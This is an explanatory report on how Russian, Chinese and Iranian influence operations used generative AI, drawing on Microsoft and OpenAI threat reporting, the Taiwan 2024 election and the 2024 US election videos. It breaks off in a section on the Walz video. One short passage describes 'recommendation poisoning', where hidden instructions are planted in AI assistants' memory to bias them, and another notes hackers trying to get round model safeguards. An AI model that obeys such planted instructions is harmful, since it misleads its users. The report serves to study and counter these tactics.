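# Microsoft's assessments of Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence operations that use AI

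## Microsoft's analysts and the February 2024 account records

Influence operations are covert or deceptive campaigns by or for a state to change what a foreign audience believes, discusses or does. Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations have used generative AI widely since at least 2024, and most of the AI content that analysts have traced reached few people. Much of the public evidence comes from Microsoft and OpenAI, and it is uneven.

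The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) tracks these campaigns for Microsoft. It grew out of Miburo, a small firm specialising in foreign influence operations, which Microsoft bought in 2022. Clint Watts, a former US Army officer and FBI special agent, founded Miburo and went on to head MTAC. MTAC is part of the larger Microsoft Threat Intelligence group, whose other analysts track hackers who break into networks to spy, steal or extort. The two groups of analysts study different people doing different work, though they share data and a government may well employ both hackers and propagandists in the same campaign. Microsoft's general use of the term "threat actors" can obscure this difference.

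An actor is a group that analysts track under one name because its methods, accounts or infrastructure match. Since 2023 Microsoft has named actors after weather. Blizzard marks a Russian group, Typhoon a Chinese one, Sandstorm an Iranian one and Sleet a North Korean one, while Flood marks an influence actor from any country. Storm plus a number is a provisional label for a group that the analysts have not fully identified. It does not show which country the group is from, or whether it hacks or spreads propaganda. When the analysts are more certain, they assign a permanent name. For example, Storm-1877 became Coral Sleet, and Storm-1376 became Taizi Flood, the Chinese propaganda network that most researchers call Spamouflage.

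### Prompts, posts and view counts

Claims about AI in influence operations rest on three kinds of evidence: records of what the operators typed into AI models, the content they published, and its view counts.

A company that runs a model as an online service can inspect its account records, which contain the prompts each account enters and the text the model returns. These records are unusually revealing because operators paste in instructions from their managers, unfinished drafts and even progress reports to their superiors. But the company often cannot tell where the text went next, and it has no record of what the same operator did with a rival's model or with one running on a local computer.

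Analysts can study the message and language errors in published posts, videos and fake websites, as well as the network of accounts that spread them. They often have to guess whether AI wrote a given post unless someone has the matching account records. A post may also be clever and fluent but have no readers.

View counts are the most direct measure of an audience, but they are crude. OpenAI (2025) counted some 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos in which an AI newsreader presented material from a Russian operation, Stop News. That averages 5,100 views a video, yet OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that news media had cited them. Engagement (likes, replies and shares) can also mislead. OpenAI found that the only replies and reposts for a Chinese operation nicknamed Nine-emdash Line often came from the operation's other accounts. View counts also don't show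 whether a video changed anyone's mind, which would take surveys or experiments with the people who watched.

OpenAI summarizes all this as a grade on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure published by the Brookings Institution. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform and finds no outside audience. A Category 2 operation is active on several platforms but still finds no outside audience. In Category 3 it spreads into real communities on several platforms, and in Category 4 it reaches mainstream media. In Category 5 prominent people amplify it, and in Category 6 it has consequences such as a change of policy. The grade applies to the whole operation, so a high grade doesn't prove that the AI-generated content caused the impact.

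### The post of 14 February 2024

OpenAI dates its public threat reporting from February 2024, when it and Microsoft released joint research. Microsoft's part was a blog post, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*.

Microsoft was then tracking more than 300 actors, 160 of them tied to states, and already knew some of the digital identities and servers they used. It shared activity from that infrastructure with OpenAI, which looked for misuse of its own services and closed the accounts it found. This method is good for attributing prompts to a known group but poor for measuring how common misuse is, because it can only catch actors Microsoft already knew, working from infrastructure it already watched. Microsoft called the five groups in the post a sample.

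Forest Blizzard, part of Russian military intelligence, researched satellite communication and radar imaging, both clearly relevant to the war in Ukraine, and sought help with basic scripts. Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group that impersonates universities and charities to draw out experts on North Korea, looked up think tanks and specialists and read about publicly known software flaws. It also drafted text that was probably for phishing, which uses messages to trick people into giving up information or access. Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, generated phishing emails too, including one posing as an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website. It also asked for coding help and ways to avoid detection.

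The Chinese group Charcoal Typhoon used the models for translation, scripting and research into companies and security tools. Salmon Typhoon, also Chinese, used them much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, well-known individuals and regional politics. When the group asked for code that looked malicious, the model declined.

Microsoft reported that neither it nor OpenAI had yet observed any "particularly novel or unique" AI-enabled technique, and that their research had identified no significant attack using the language models they "monitor closely". The second finding leaves out every model the two companies do not monitor. In its companion post, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI similarly judged that GPT-4, its best model at the time, gave only limited, incremental help with malicious cyber tasks beyond what ordinary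 tools already offered. Both companies' judgements concern the models of 2023 and early 2024 and cannot substitute for an assessment of later ones.

In the post, Microsoft Threat Intelligence covers five hacking or espionage groups and describes none of them as publishing propaganda. An appendix sorts malicious uses of language models into nine categories, such as reconnaissance, scripting and vulnerability research, none of which is writing for a public audience. Microsoft's *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI*, a companion magazine issue that also promotes the company's security products, describes the five groups as using the models "to augment cyberoperations".

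Elsewhere in the post, Microsoft announced principles that cover influence actors, which it calls "advanced persistent manipulators", as well as hackers and criminals. Hacking sometimes supports influence operations too. The military intelligence unit behind Forest Blizzard stole the Democratic Party emails that Russia leaked during the 2016 US election. But the 2024 case studies include nothing like this, so the absence of significant attacks in them is not evidence for or against the idea that AI helps propagandists.

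### When the users are propagandists

Better evidence on that question came in May, when OpenAI published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). The report covered five campaigns: Bad Grammar and Doppelganger from Russia, Spamouflage from China, the International Union of Virtual Media from Iran, and one by STOIC, a commercial firm in Israel.

The prompts look very different from the hackers'. Operators generated short comments and longer articles in several languages, made up names and biographies for fake accounts, and in some cases wrote replies to their own posts to simulate conversation. AI helped them produce more text with fewer language mistakes, but it did not bring them readers. OpenAI graded none of the five above Category 2. Some operators carelessly published the model's refusal messages. OpenAI also admitted that it did not always know how operators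 distributed its models' output.

Later cases included Storm-2035, an Iranian network of websites posing as US news outlets. By October 2025, the total was over 40 networks, including scam and hacking networks, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The grades for the influence operations described here are as follows.

| Reported | Operation | Apparent origin | Breakout category |
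|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations, including Doppelganger and Spamouflage | Russia, China, Iran, Israel | 2 at most |
| October 2024 | Stop News | Russia | 3 (original assessment) |
| October 2025 | Nine-emdash Line | China | 2 |
| February 2026 | Fish Food | Russia | High 3 |
| February 2026 | No Bell | Russia | Low 4 |
| February 2026 | Trolling Stone | Russian speakers and a user in Pakistan | Low 4 |
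| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | China | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Low 3 |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | 5 |

The highest grade has risen from 2 to 5 in under two and a half years, so "low reach" needs qualifying. Better AI does not seem to be the main reason, since every operation at Category 4 or above got its stories into real news outlets. No Bell, for instance, placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he existed. The operation's Facebook pages had at most about 3,000 followers.

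OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the nearest thing to an experiment. An operator in Fish Food, a content farm linked to the Russian network Rybar, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that follower counts were the more likely explanation for the difference. That seems right, but this is one batch of tweets, and because AI wrote all of them, the comparison cannot show whether human-written tweets would have done better or worse.

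The same report contains the richest set of account records so far. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", a programme of propaganda and harassment aimed at dissidents and foreign politicians. According to one status report, a single province had 300 operators. Another recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) had drawn over 300 shares or comments. An outside analyst could not have compiled that figure, and an operator would have had little reason to invent it.

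These records also show how a provider can lose track of an operation. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who would soon become Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, carried out without ChatGPT. Other reports described teams using Chinese models on their own machines. OpenAI searched for the campaign's hashtags and found them on YouTube videos with single-digit views and on a meme on the art site Pixiv that peaked at 108 views. It may have missed some posts, since the user reported that the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

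OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes other Chinese accounts. One user described the accounts it ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for massed online commenters. The operators specified that cartoons attacking US trade policy should depict President Trump and never Xi Jinping. Most of the posts also drew little or no visible response.

AI played a small part in several of the 2026 cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a self-styled expert community whose website was full of scholarship and had an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The operation used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. Investigators sampled 36 of the site's scholarly articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

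Dark Clark, the only operation to reach Category 5, used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes the operators as a Russian group behind a fake research centre in Latin America. In most cases, Bot Mutiny adds, OpenAI did not catch them creating campaign content with its models. However, Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they also produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

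Operators' reports to their bosses are poor evidence of how effective an operation was. The Dark Clark operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima, posing as the local education authority, to tell them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the nationalist Stepan Bandera. Matching stories did appear in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". Account records are strong evidence of what propagandists wanted and how they organised the work, but researchers have to find the posts to learn what they achieved.

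### The March 2026 study

Microsoft's 2024 post described hacking groups trying out a new technology. The post now points to newer Microsoft research, *AI as tradecraft* (2026), which describes groups that routinely use AI at every stage of an attack, from researching targets to sorting stolen data, and that are working to get round the models' safeguards. Its main examples are North Korean. Jasper Sleet uses AI to win remote jobs in the West under false identities and then to keep them, with generated CVs, altered photographs and help answering colleagues' emails. Coral Sleet has used AI agents, which carry out a chain of steps with little prompting, to build fake company websites and set up the infrastructure behind them.

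Microsoft did not repeat its 2024 statement that it had identified no significant attacks, but it said that humans still chose the targets and made the decisions. It also said that as of March 2026 it had not observed hackers using agents on a large scale, mostly because the agents were unreliable. The comparison with 2024 is loose because only Emerald Sleet reappears from the original five groups, and its example comes from the earlier post. The study therefore cannot show how Forest Blizzard or Salmon Typhoon changed their habits.

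The study contains almost nothing on propaganda. It mentions influence operations in a passage on "recommendation poisoning", in which companies plant hidden instructions in the memory of AI assistants to make the assistants favour their products. Microsoft warned that hostile actors could use the same technique to sway opinion, but so far it had seen only marketers use it.

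## Chinese AI content in Taiwan's election and the United States

In September 2023, four months before Taiwan's presidential election, MTAC warned in the Microsoft blog post *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities* that over the previous year China had developed the ability to generate images automatically for influence operations meant to mimic US voters across the political spectrum. Many of the images dealt with divisive subjects such as gun violence, or disparaged US politicians and national symbols. MTAC thought they most likely came from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step.

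The full report, Microsoft's *Sophistication, scope, and scale* (2023), treats the fake voters and the AI images as separate developments. The fake voters appeared before the 2022 midterm elections, and real people ran those accounts under invented or stolen identities. Suspected Chinese accounts began posting the AI images in about March 2023. An image generator could illustrate a fake voter's posts, but the report contains no evidence that AI did the impersonating.

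Microsoft said that the images had drawn more engagement from authentic users than the awkward visuals of earlier campaigns, and that people reposted them more often, despite errors such as a Statue of Liberty with too many fingers on the hand holding the torch. It gave no figures for either claim. Coordinated accounts can also inflate repost counts. In the same report, Microsoft described two posts of a video urging Taiwan to surrender to Beijing that had 10,000 and 1,500 shares but only one comment each, and took this as a sign of coordinated accounts.

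Google later found something similar on a small scale. *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* (Butler, 2024) cites research by Mandiant, Google's security firm, on Spamouflage, which Google calls DRAGONBRIDGE. Mandiant found that a small part of the network's US political activity, mainly on X, got more engagement than usual from seemingly authentic users. Those accounts used AI images, but they also posed as US residents, copied real people's posts and joined "follow trains" to gain followers, so it is unclear how much of the extra engagement was due to AI.

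### The Taiwan cases

Taiwan elected a president and a legislature on 13 January 2024. In April, Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024) described a notable rise before the election in Chinese AI content featuring Taiwanese politicians. Microsoft said this was the first time it had witnessed a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election, though there may have been earlier cases it did not see. It did not attribute all of the content to one group, but said that Spamouflage had amplified several of the items on Microsoft's timeline of the election and had created content in at least two campaigns.

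Spamouflage made its most direct attempt to sway voters on election day, when it posted videos in which a voice that sounded like Terry Gou's endorsed another candidate. Gou, the billionaire founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, had run for president as an independent and dropped out in November. Microsoft judged that the voice was likely AI-generated because Gou had made no such statement. His not having made it shows that the recording was fake, but an impressionist or a skilled editor could also have produced it. Microsoft said that YouTube acted before the clips reached a significant number of users, but did not say how many they reached.

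Taiwanese fact-checkers had firmer evidence about a different recording, in which William Lai, the candidate of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), seemed to call himself "immoral Lai". *Seeing is not believing (part II)* (Li, 2024) reports that the Taiwan FactCheck Center sent the recording to forensic experts and concluded that the voice was synthetic.

A letter in Gou's name endorsing the same candidate had circulated days before the Gou audio. *Gou's office says it could take legal action over letter* (Wu, Lin and Chung, 2024) reported that the letter backed Hou You-yi of the opposition Kuomintang. Microsoft called the letter fake but did not say who wrote it or that AI was involved. It may well have come from Taiwan. John Hsuan, a senior figure at the Taiwanese chipmaker United Microelectronics, said that the letter had "passed through his hands" and that he believed it expressed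 what Gou wanted to say, though he could not confirm that Gou had read it. Gou's office accused Hsuan of fabricating claims and reserved the right to sue. On this evidence, Spamouflage used the audio to support an endorsement story that was already in the news, rather than inventing the endorsement itself.

The AI newsreaders were a much larger effort. Spamouflage had used them since at least February 2023 and made many more before the election with CapCut, a video editor owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Nick Monaco, an MTAC analyst, played down the ByteDance connection in *Gingham Typhoon's Cyber Expansion Into the South Pacific*, a 2024 episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. He said that "propagandists are pragmatists" and that CapCut was a tool they had available.

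Many of the newsreaders promoted "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", a 318-page document that falsely accused Taiwan's outgoing president of corruption and promiscuity. *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), an independent study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), counted at least 490 YouTube videos about the document between 4 and 10 January, after which YouTube suspended the channels. According to ASPI, one presenter appeared to be an avatar that the US company D-ID offers only to paying subscribers, and another video seemed to come from Weta365, an app from the Chinese company Mobvoi. ASPI linked the wider network to Spamouflage because the network's accounts had taken part in earlier Spamouflage campaigns and tended to post between 9am and 9pm Beijing time.

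Google was best placed to measure the audience because it owns YouTube. Butler described thousands of videos and comments about the "secret history", with almost no engagement from real users. Some of the newsreaders looked realistic at first glance, while others were obviously computer animations.

The cruder countdown memes had appeared in December. They gave the number of days left to remove the DPP from power, and some accused Lai of embezzling infrastructure funds. Microsoft said that Spamouflage "promoted" them, which leaves open who made them. It also called them AI-generated without explaining how it knew. The memes used mainland China's simplified characters, which Taiwan does not use. Microsoft gave no figures for their reach.

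CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers turn to AI to meddle in elections* says Microsoft's report also included a video in which a woman alleged that Lai had mistresses and illegitimate children. The rumours were about ten years old. The Taiwan FactCheck Center identified the woman as AI-generated from her lip movements, her facial features and the blurred objects behind her. Li reports that the centre found 101 fake accounts pushing the video, that 98 of them had first posted between September and December 2022, and that almost none had posted anything else. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau found that Facebook pages, some run from Cambodia and Myanmar, then shared such videos in Taiwanese groups about entertainment, religion and local affairs. That was a plausible route to real voters, but according to *選舉傳言新招!*, an article by 陳 (Chen) on the centre's Chinese-language site, the centre's monitoring at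 the time suggested that the videos had little influence.

### "AI surges (but fails to sway)"

That was Microsoft's heading for its account of the Taiwan campaigns. Its examples reasonably support the claim of a surge, but the report has no view counts for any of the Taiwan items and no polls or other measure of opinion, so readers cannot check the "fails to sway" judgement.

Google's data make the claim of low reach, at least, much more credible. In 2023 the company disabled more than 57,000 Spamouflage channels on YouTube, 80% of which had no subscribers. It also suspended over 900,000 of their videos, of which more than 65% had fewer than 100 views and 30% had none. Butler adds that AI-generated images and videos had not brought significantly more engagement. Google's totals include much non-political spam and cover only one of the platforms Spamouflage used in the Taiwan campaign. Google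 also has an interest in showing that its moderation works. Even so, nothing in the Taiwanese or Australian research suggests that the newsreaders reached a large audience.

ASPI judged that Chinese interference probably had minimal impact on the result, though it said the effect was hard to assess, and gave much of the credit to Taiwan's civil society groups. Lai won the presidency, but the DPP lost its majority in the legislature. ASPI thought domestic policy and the cost of living were more likely explanations for that loss than Chinese propaganda. Lai's win doesn't show whether the campaign had an effect, since he could have lost some votes to it and still won.

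A second Chinese group was more successful with a forged document. On 7 January an anonymous user of a hacking forum posted a fake DNA test purporting to show that Lai had an illegitimate child. ASPI found nearly 20,000 mentions of the supposed son by fake accounts, more than 13,000 of them on the eve of the vote, around the time the China Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, covered the allegation. The newspaper coverage is better evidence that the allegation reached real people, since mentions by fake accounts measure only effort. ASPI did not suggest that the forger had used AI.

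Chinese AI videos can find viewers. In late 2023 ASPI found a separate network of YouTube channels that used AI-generated presenters and voiceovers to argue, among other things, that China was winning its technology war with the United States. The network had just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. It was not an election campaign, and it had been able to build a following, whereas the "secret history" videos lasted a week at most. ASPI worried that Spamouflage could build a similar audience, particularly outside election periods, when fewer people are watching for it.

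### Distortion

Views per video may be the wrong measure if the aim is to make an opinion look common. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 35 people in Taiwan in the weeks around the vote, most of whom worked to track or counter propaganda. Many had expected deepfakes, but these were relatively rare. The interviewees saw deception as one part of a wider effort at distortion, which means amplifying some narratives and drowning out others. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared it to a denial-of-service attack, in which junk traffic overwhelms a website.

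AI helps with this in two main ways. A language model can word every copy of a message differently, which makes an operation harder to catch than one that pastes the same text thousands of times. Daepp and colleagues call this "AIPasta" and give the Taiwan newsreader videos as an example. AI also translates. Taiwanese analysts have long caught mainland operators through mistakes in converting simplified characters to traditional ones, as in the Lai memes, and a good model makes fewer of these mistakes. Ethan Tu, the founder of the research group Taiwan AI Labs, described suspicious accounts that argued in Chinese on a Taiwanese forum while also arguing in English in the United States. He thought real Taiwanese people could not have switched so quickly and so well.

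The study has limited evidence for its theory. Its most direct testimony on evading detection comes from an influencer in India, where the team did a second set of interviews. In Taiwan, the team interviewed no one who made propaganda, and the interviewees were mostly experts rather than members of the audience. The study is also not fully independent of MTAC, since Daepp works at Microsoft Research and the team acknowledges Monaco's guidance.

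Still, a flood of posts can make an opinion look more popular than it is, which is a reason not to dismiss the newsreaders on their view counts alone. Spamouflage also left comments linking to the "secret history" under legitimate users' videos, where people who never watched a newsreader could have seen them. Google did not say how many people saw them. But the distortion only works if real people see the posts, and Monaco said that Spamouflage's content often reached only its other accounts.

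Taiwan's ruling party, the DPP, has continued to warn about Chinese deepfakes, precisely targeted misinformation and fake accounts that mimic local voices. OECD's *AI-Driven Election Interference Targets Taiwan's 2026 Elections* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, records these warnings. The DPP is competing in the 2026 elections and is a frequent target, so its warnings are weak evidence of how many voters the content reached.

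### American audiences

Spamouflage's best-known AI campaign aimed at the United States began in August 2023, as wildfires burned on the Hawaiian island of Maui. Spamouflage claimed that the US government had started the fires to test a "weather weapon", and illustrated the posts with AI-generated images of burning roads and houses. Monaco said that MTAC had identified the images with in-house tools and other techniques, which he did not describe. The posts appeared in at least 31 languages on dozens of websites and platforms, but Microsoft published no figures for how many people saw the images.

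By the following summer, Microsoft had seen a Chinese actor use generative AI in its US election work with "limited to no impact", according to the company's report *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024). The report's section on China gives no example of AI content. It describes hundreds of Spamouflage accounts that posed as student protesters during the pro-Palestinian demonstrations at US universities. Some posted left-wing messages in right-wing groups, either to provoke people or because the operators had misjudged the audience.

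The same section introduces Storm-1852, a Chinese actor that had begun making short videos criticising the US government and mocking President Biden as unfit for office. One had over 145,000 views and some had several hundred thousand. Microsoft noted that these figures were far higher than those of Spamouflage's campaigns but still small overall. It called the videos "original" and did not say that AI had made them, so their view counts are not evidence that AI content attracts viewers, and the change of format may be enough to explain the increase.

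In late September 2024 Spamouflage began attacking Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee and longtime critic of China, and by early October it was promoting her Democratic opponent, Gloria Johnson. Its accounts tagged politicians, celebrities and news outlets to get attention, but as of 23 October they had received almost no engagement from real users, according to Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024). Posts attacking Barry Moore, a Republican congressman from Alabama, for supporting Israel often used antisemitic language and did get some response from real users. Microsoft did not report any use of AI in either case.

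US intelligence agencies did not think China was trying to influence the presidential race. Their early October assessment, *30 Days Until Election 2024* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2024), was that China was trying to influence congressional races involving candidates of either party whom it saw as a threat to its core interests, especially over Taiwan. The campaign against Blackburn fits that assessment well. Storm-1852's videos fit it less well, although mocking a president is not the same as backing a rival.

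## Russian and Iranian operations in the 2024 US election reports

Russia and Iran took a more direct interest than China in who became president. MTAC tracked all three across five election reports between November 2023 and October 2024. Its fullest statement on AI is in the second report, Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election*, published on 17 April 2024.

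Microsoft concluded that high-quality deepfake videos had not caused the mass deception many people had feared. AI content from state actors had rarely reached many people on social media, and the analysts had seen it deceive an audience in only a few cases. Fake news stories carrying the logos of real outlets, a simple kind of forgery common in Russian operations, drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video MTAC had assessed.

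Microsoft did not publish its log of cases of state actors using AI, the number of cases or the view counts, so readers cannot check the claim of "several times". The comparison also covers only fully synthetic video. It leaves out real footage with an AI-made part, such as a cloned voice, although Microsoft considered such footage more convincing.

### The five conditions

Microsoft listed five conditions under which AI content is more likely to spread or deceive:

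- The content is AI-enhanced rather than fully AI-generated. Synthetic videos of Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky had become routine, but people quickly debunked them because almost everything in them was fake. A little AI audio over authentic footage was more convincing, and cheaper to make.
- It is audio rather than video. Cloning a voice takes less computing power, and a recording has none of the visual clues that give away a fake video. Microsoft's example was a fake recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová that circulated around an election.
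- People encounter it in private. On a public platform, someone in the crowd usually spots the fake and says so. A person who gets a phone call or a direct message has to judge it alone.
- It appears during a crisis or breaking news, when people are frightened and the facts are unclear.
- It imitates someone the audience barely knows. American voters had seen hundreds of videos of the presidential candidates, but few would notice something odd about a local election worker.

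All five are plausible, but there is little published evidence for them. Microsoft supported the point about crises with the Maui wildfire images, which show that Spamouflage tried to exploit a disaster but not that it fooled anyone. The election worker example is hypothetical. Fakes in private messages are especially hard to study because outside analysts cannot see most of them. Microsoft also attributed much of audio's success to people hearing it in private, so audio may have less of an advantage on a public platform.

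Microsoft predicted that the simplest manipulations would probably have the most impact on the election. It added that if anyone launched a sophisticated deepfake in November, the tool used to make it had probably not yet reached the market.

### Storm-1516 and the invented hit-and-run

Storm-1516 is a Russian group known for staged videos in which hired actors or false witnesses tell invented stories. In April Microsoft described how the group launders these stories to hide their origin. A supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist first tells the story on a video channel created for the purpose. Seemingly unrelated websites then cover it as news. Some pose as American outlets, such as DC Weekly and the misspelt Miami Chronical. Russian officials, expatriates and sympathisers amplify the story, and after some days or weeks Americans repost it, probably without knowing where it came from.

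At first, most of these stories attacked Ukraine. Storm-1516 turned to the US election in late April 2024, and in late August to Kamala Harris, who had replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate. Its best-documented story about her falsely accused her of a hit-and-run. Czopek and Tuquero (2024) traced the story for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *No proof Kamala Harris injured a person in 2011 car crash*.

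On 20 August someone registered a web address for "KBSF San Francisco News", a television channel that did not exist. On 2 September the site published a story and a video in which a woman calling herself Alicia Brown said Harris had hit her with a car in 2011 and driven away, leaving her unable to walk. The video included a photograph from a 2018 crash in Guam and X-ray images from medical journals. San Francisco police found no record of the alleged 2011 crash.

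American accounts were sharing the story by about 11am the next day. The earliest post Czopek and Tuquero found came from a self-described "conspiracy theorist" with a paid X subscription. Minutes later an account from a pro-Trump network of meme makers shared it too, and one of its posts drew over 700,000 views. A third account's post drew more than 1.8 million views. By midday on 4 September the fake news site had stopped responding.

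Storm-1516 seems to have skipped a step here by putting the video straight on the fake news site, and the video reached Americans in about a day rather than weeks. Storm-1516 followed the usual sequence more closely later that month with a video in which a fake park ranger accused Harris of killing an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. The video went up on a YouTube channel with no other videos, and Storm-1516's websites and channels promoted the story. A correspondent for the Russian state broadcaster RT then linked to one of those websites. Microsoft considered the video clearly scripted and unconvincing. It thought Storm-1516's strength was fabricating a superficial trail of evidence for sensational claims.

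Clint Watts, the head of MTAC, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2024) that people get more heated as an election approaches, and that they take in information from sources they don't know how to evaluate.

The woman in the hit-and-run video was probably not AI-generated. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Czopek and Tuquero that the interview was most likely staged. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo could not confirm any use of generative AI, and noted sighs and slurred sounds that are difficult to produce with AI models. Michigan Public (2024) reported that US intelligence officials also described the video as staged.

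### Storm-1679 and Volga Flood

Storm-1679, another Russian actor, specialises in spoofs, false content in the style of a real news outlet or agency. In the summer of 2023 it released *Olympics Has Fallen*, a feature-length fake Netflix documentary attacking the International Olympic Committee and one of the most elaborate AI-enhanced productions Microsoft described. Microsoft's *Russian influence efforts converge on 2024 Paris Olympic Games* (2024) describes an AI imitation of Tom Cruise's voice, slick special effects and invented five-star reviews from the New York Times and the BBC. To advertise the film, Storm-1679 tricked American celebrities into recording personal video messages, which it edited into endorsements.

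Storm-1679's other Olympic videos were shorter and simpler. A fake France 24 clip claimed that buyers had returned 24% of tickets for fear of terrorism, and fake CIA and French security service announcements warned people to stay away from the Games. The June report has no view counts for them. In August, two days before the Games ended, Microsoft said that the group had repeatedly used generative AI in its campaigns "to little effect", but again gave no figures.

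If that judgement is right, the film does not fit the five conditions neatly. It used AI audio in a larger production, which should have helped, although Cruise's voice is very familiar. The film's length may have mattered more, since few people will watch a whole film from an unknown Telegram channel.

In September 2024 Storm-1679 began targeting Harris and posting on X instead of on Russian-language Telegram channels. Its videos spoofed Wired, Fox News and the FBI. Microsoft said the videos got more engagement on X than on Telegram, but gave no numbers and did not say whether Storm-1679 had used AI to make them.

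For some Russian actors, AI's main benefit may be producing more content with the same staff. Volga Flood, Microsoft's later name for Rybar, presents itself as a grassroots military blog but is a professional propaganda enterprise. According to Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024), it was among the leading Russian actors using AI to produce more than their staff could alone. Its staff already included illustrators, mapmakers, regional analysts and linguists. Microsoft did not say how much AI had increased their output. It described only one AI item in detail, a 30-second video of immigrant zombies massing at the US southern border, posted by an account called TEXASvsUSA. Microsoft judged that Volga Flood's use of AI had little or no impact.

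The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, reached a similar view of foreign influence operations in general. ODNI said in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that generative AI was improving and speeding up parts of these operations but had not revolutionised them.

### Comparing the view counts

The September report and Microsoft's October report, *Russia, Iran, and China continue influence campaigns in final weeks* (2024), which also covered the attacks on Marsha Blackburn, include enough figures for a rough comparison. All five videos attacked Harris, her supporters or her running mate, Tim Walz.

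| Video | Actor | Use of AI | Views Microsoft reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris saying that Trump refused to "even die with dignity" | Unnamed Russian actors | AI-generated voice | Tens of thousands on X |
| Fake New York billboard about Harris | Storm-1679 | Not stated | Over 100,000 on X in four hours |
| Harris supporters attacking a supposed Trump rally-goer | Storm-1516 | None reported | Millions |
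| Hit-and-run accusation | Storm-1516 | No sign found by two experts | Millions across social media |
| Sexual assault accusation against Walz | Storm-1516 (moderate confidence) | Disputed | Nearly 5 million on X in under 24 hours |

In October Microsoft used the hit-and-run video to illustrate its conclusion that traditional techniques have "much more impact and reach" than AI-enhanced or AI-generated content. Even on a cautious reading of "millions" and "tens of thousands", that video had at least twenty times the reach of the AI-voiced one. CBS News counted more than 7 million views for X posts featuring the hit-and-run article and video.

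But the table contains only one known AI video. US officials said Russia had spread AI-generated text, images, audio and video, so that video was a small part of its output. The staged videos are not a representative sample either. PolitiFact reported that researchers at the Media Forensics Hub had linked at least 52 false stories to Storm-1516 by early October 2024, but the two Microsoft reports give view figures for only three Storm-1516 videos and none for the rhinoceros story. If Microsoft mainly reported figures for videos that did well, the typical staged video had a much smaller audience than the table suggests.

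The figures also measure different things. Some cover one platform for a few hours, while the hit-and-run figure covers several platforms and counts impressions, the number of times a post was displayed.

The videos' reach may have depended more on who shared them than on how they were made. Russian-language accounts first posted the AI-voiced Harris video, which got tens of thousands of views after an RT correspondent shared it. Large American accounts shared the hit-and-run video. The Walz video is even better evidence, because two accounts with very different reach posted it. According to The Washington Post's *Viral video attack on Tim Walz features fake former student* (2024), it attracted little attention for several hours after an obscure account posted it on 16 October. Then an anonymous account associated with the QAnon conspiracy theory repackaged it in a post that drew over 5.4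 million views in 22 hours. Microsoft's figure of nearly 5 million for "the initial video" probably refers to this second post.

Many viewers also disbelieved what they saw. Some X users compared the man in the Walz video with yearbook photographs and concluded that he was an impostor, while others dismissed the video as a deepfake. Microsoft's figures therefore support its claim about reach in these few cases, but not its claim about impact.

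### Was the Walz video made with AI?

The comparison could change completely if the operators altered the man's voice with AI. One of the most-watched videos in the table would then be AI-enhanced, with manipulated audio over real footage, the combination Microsoft had warned about in April.

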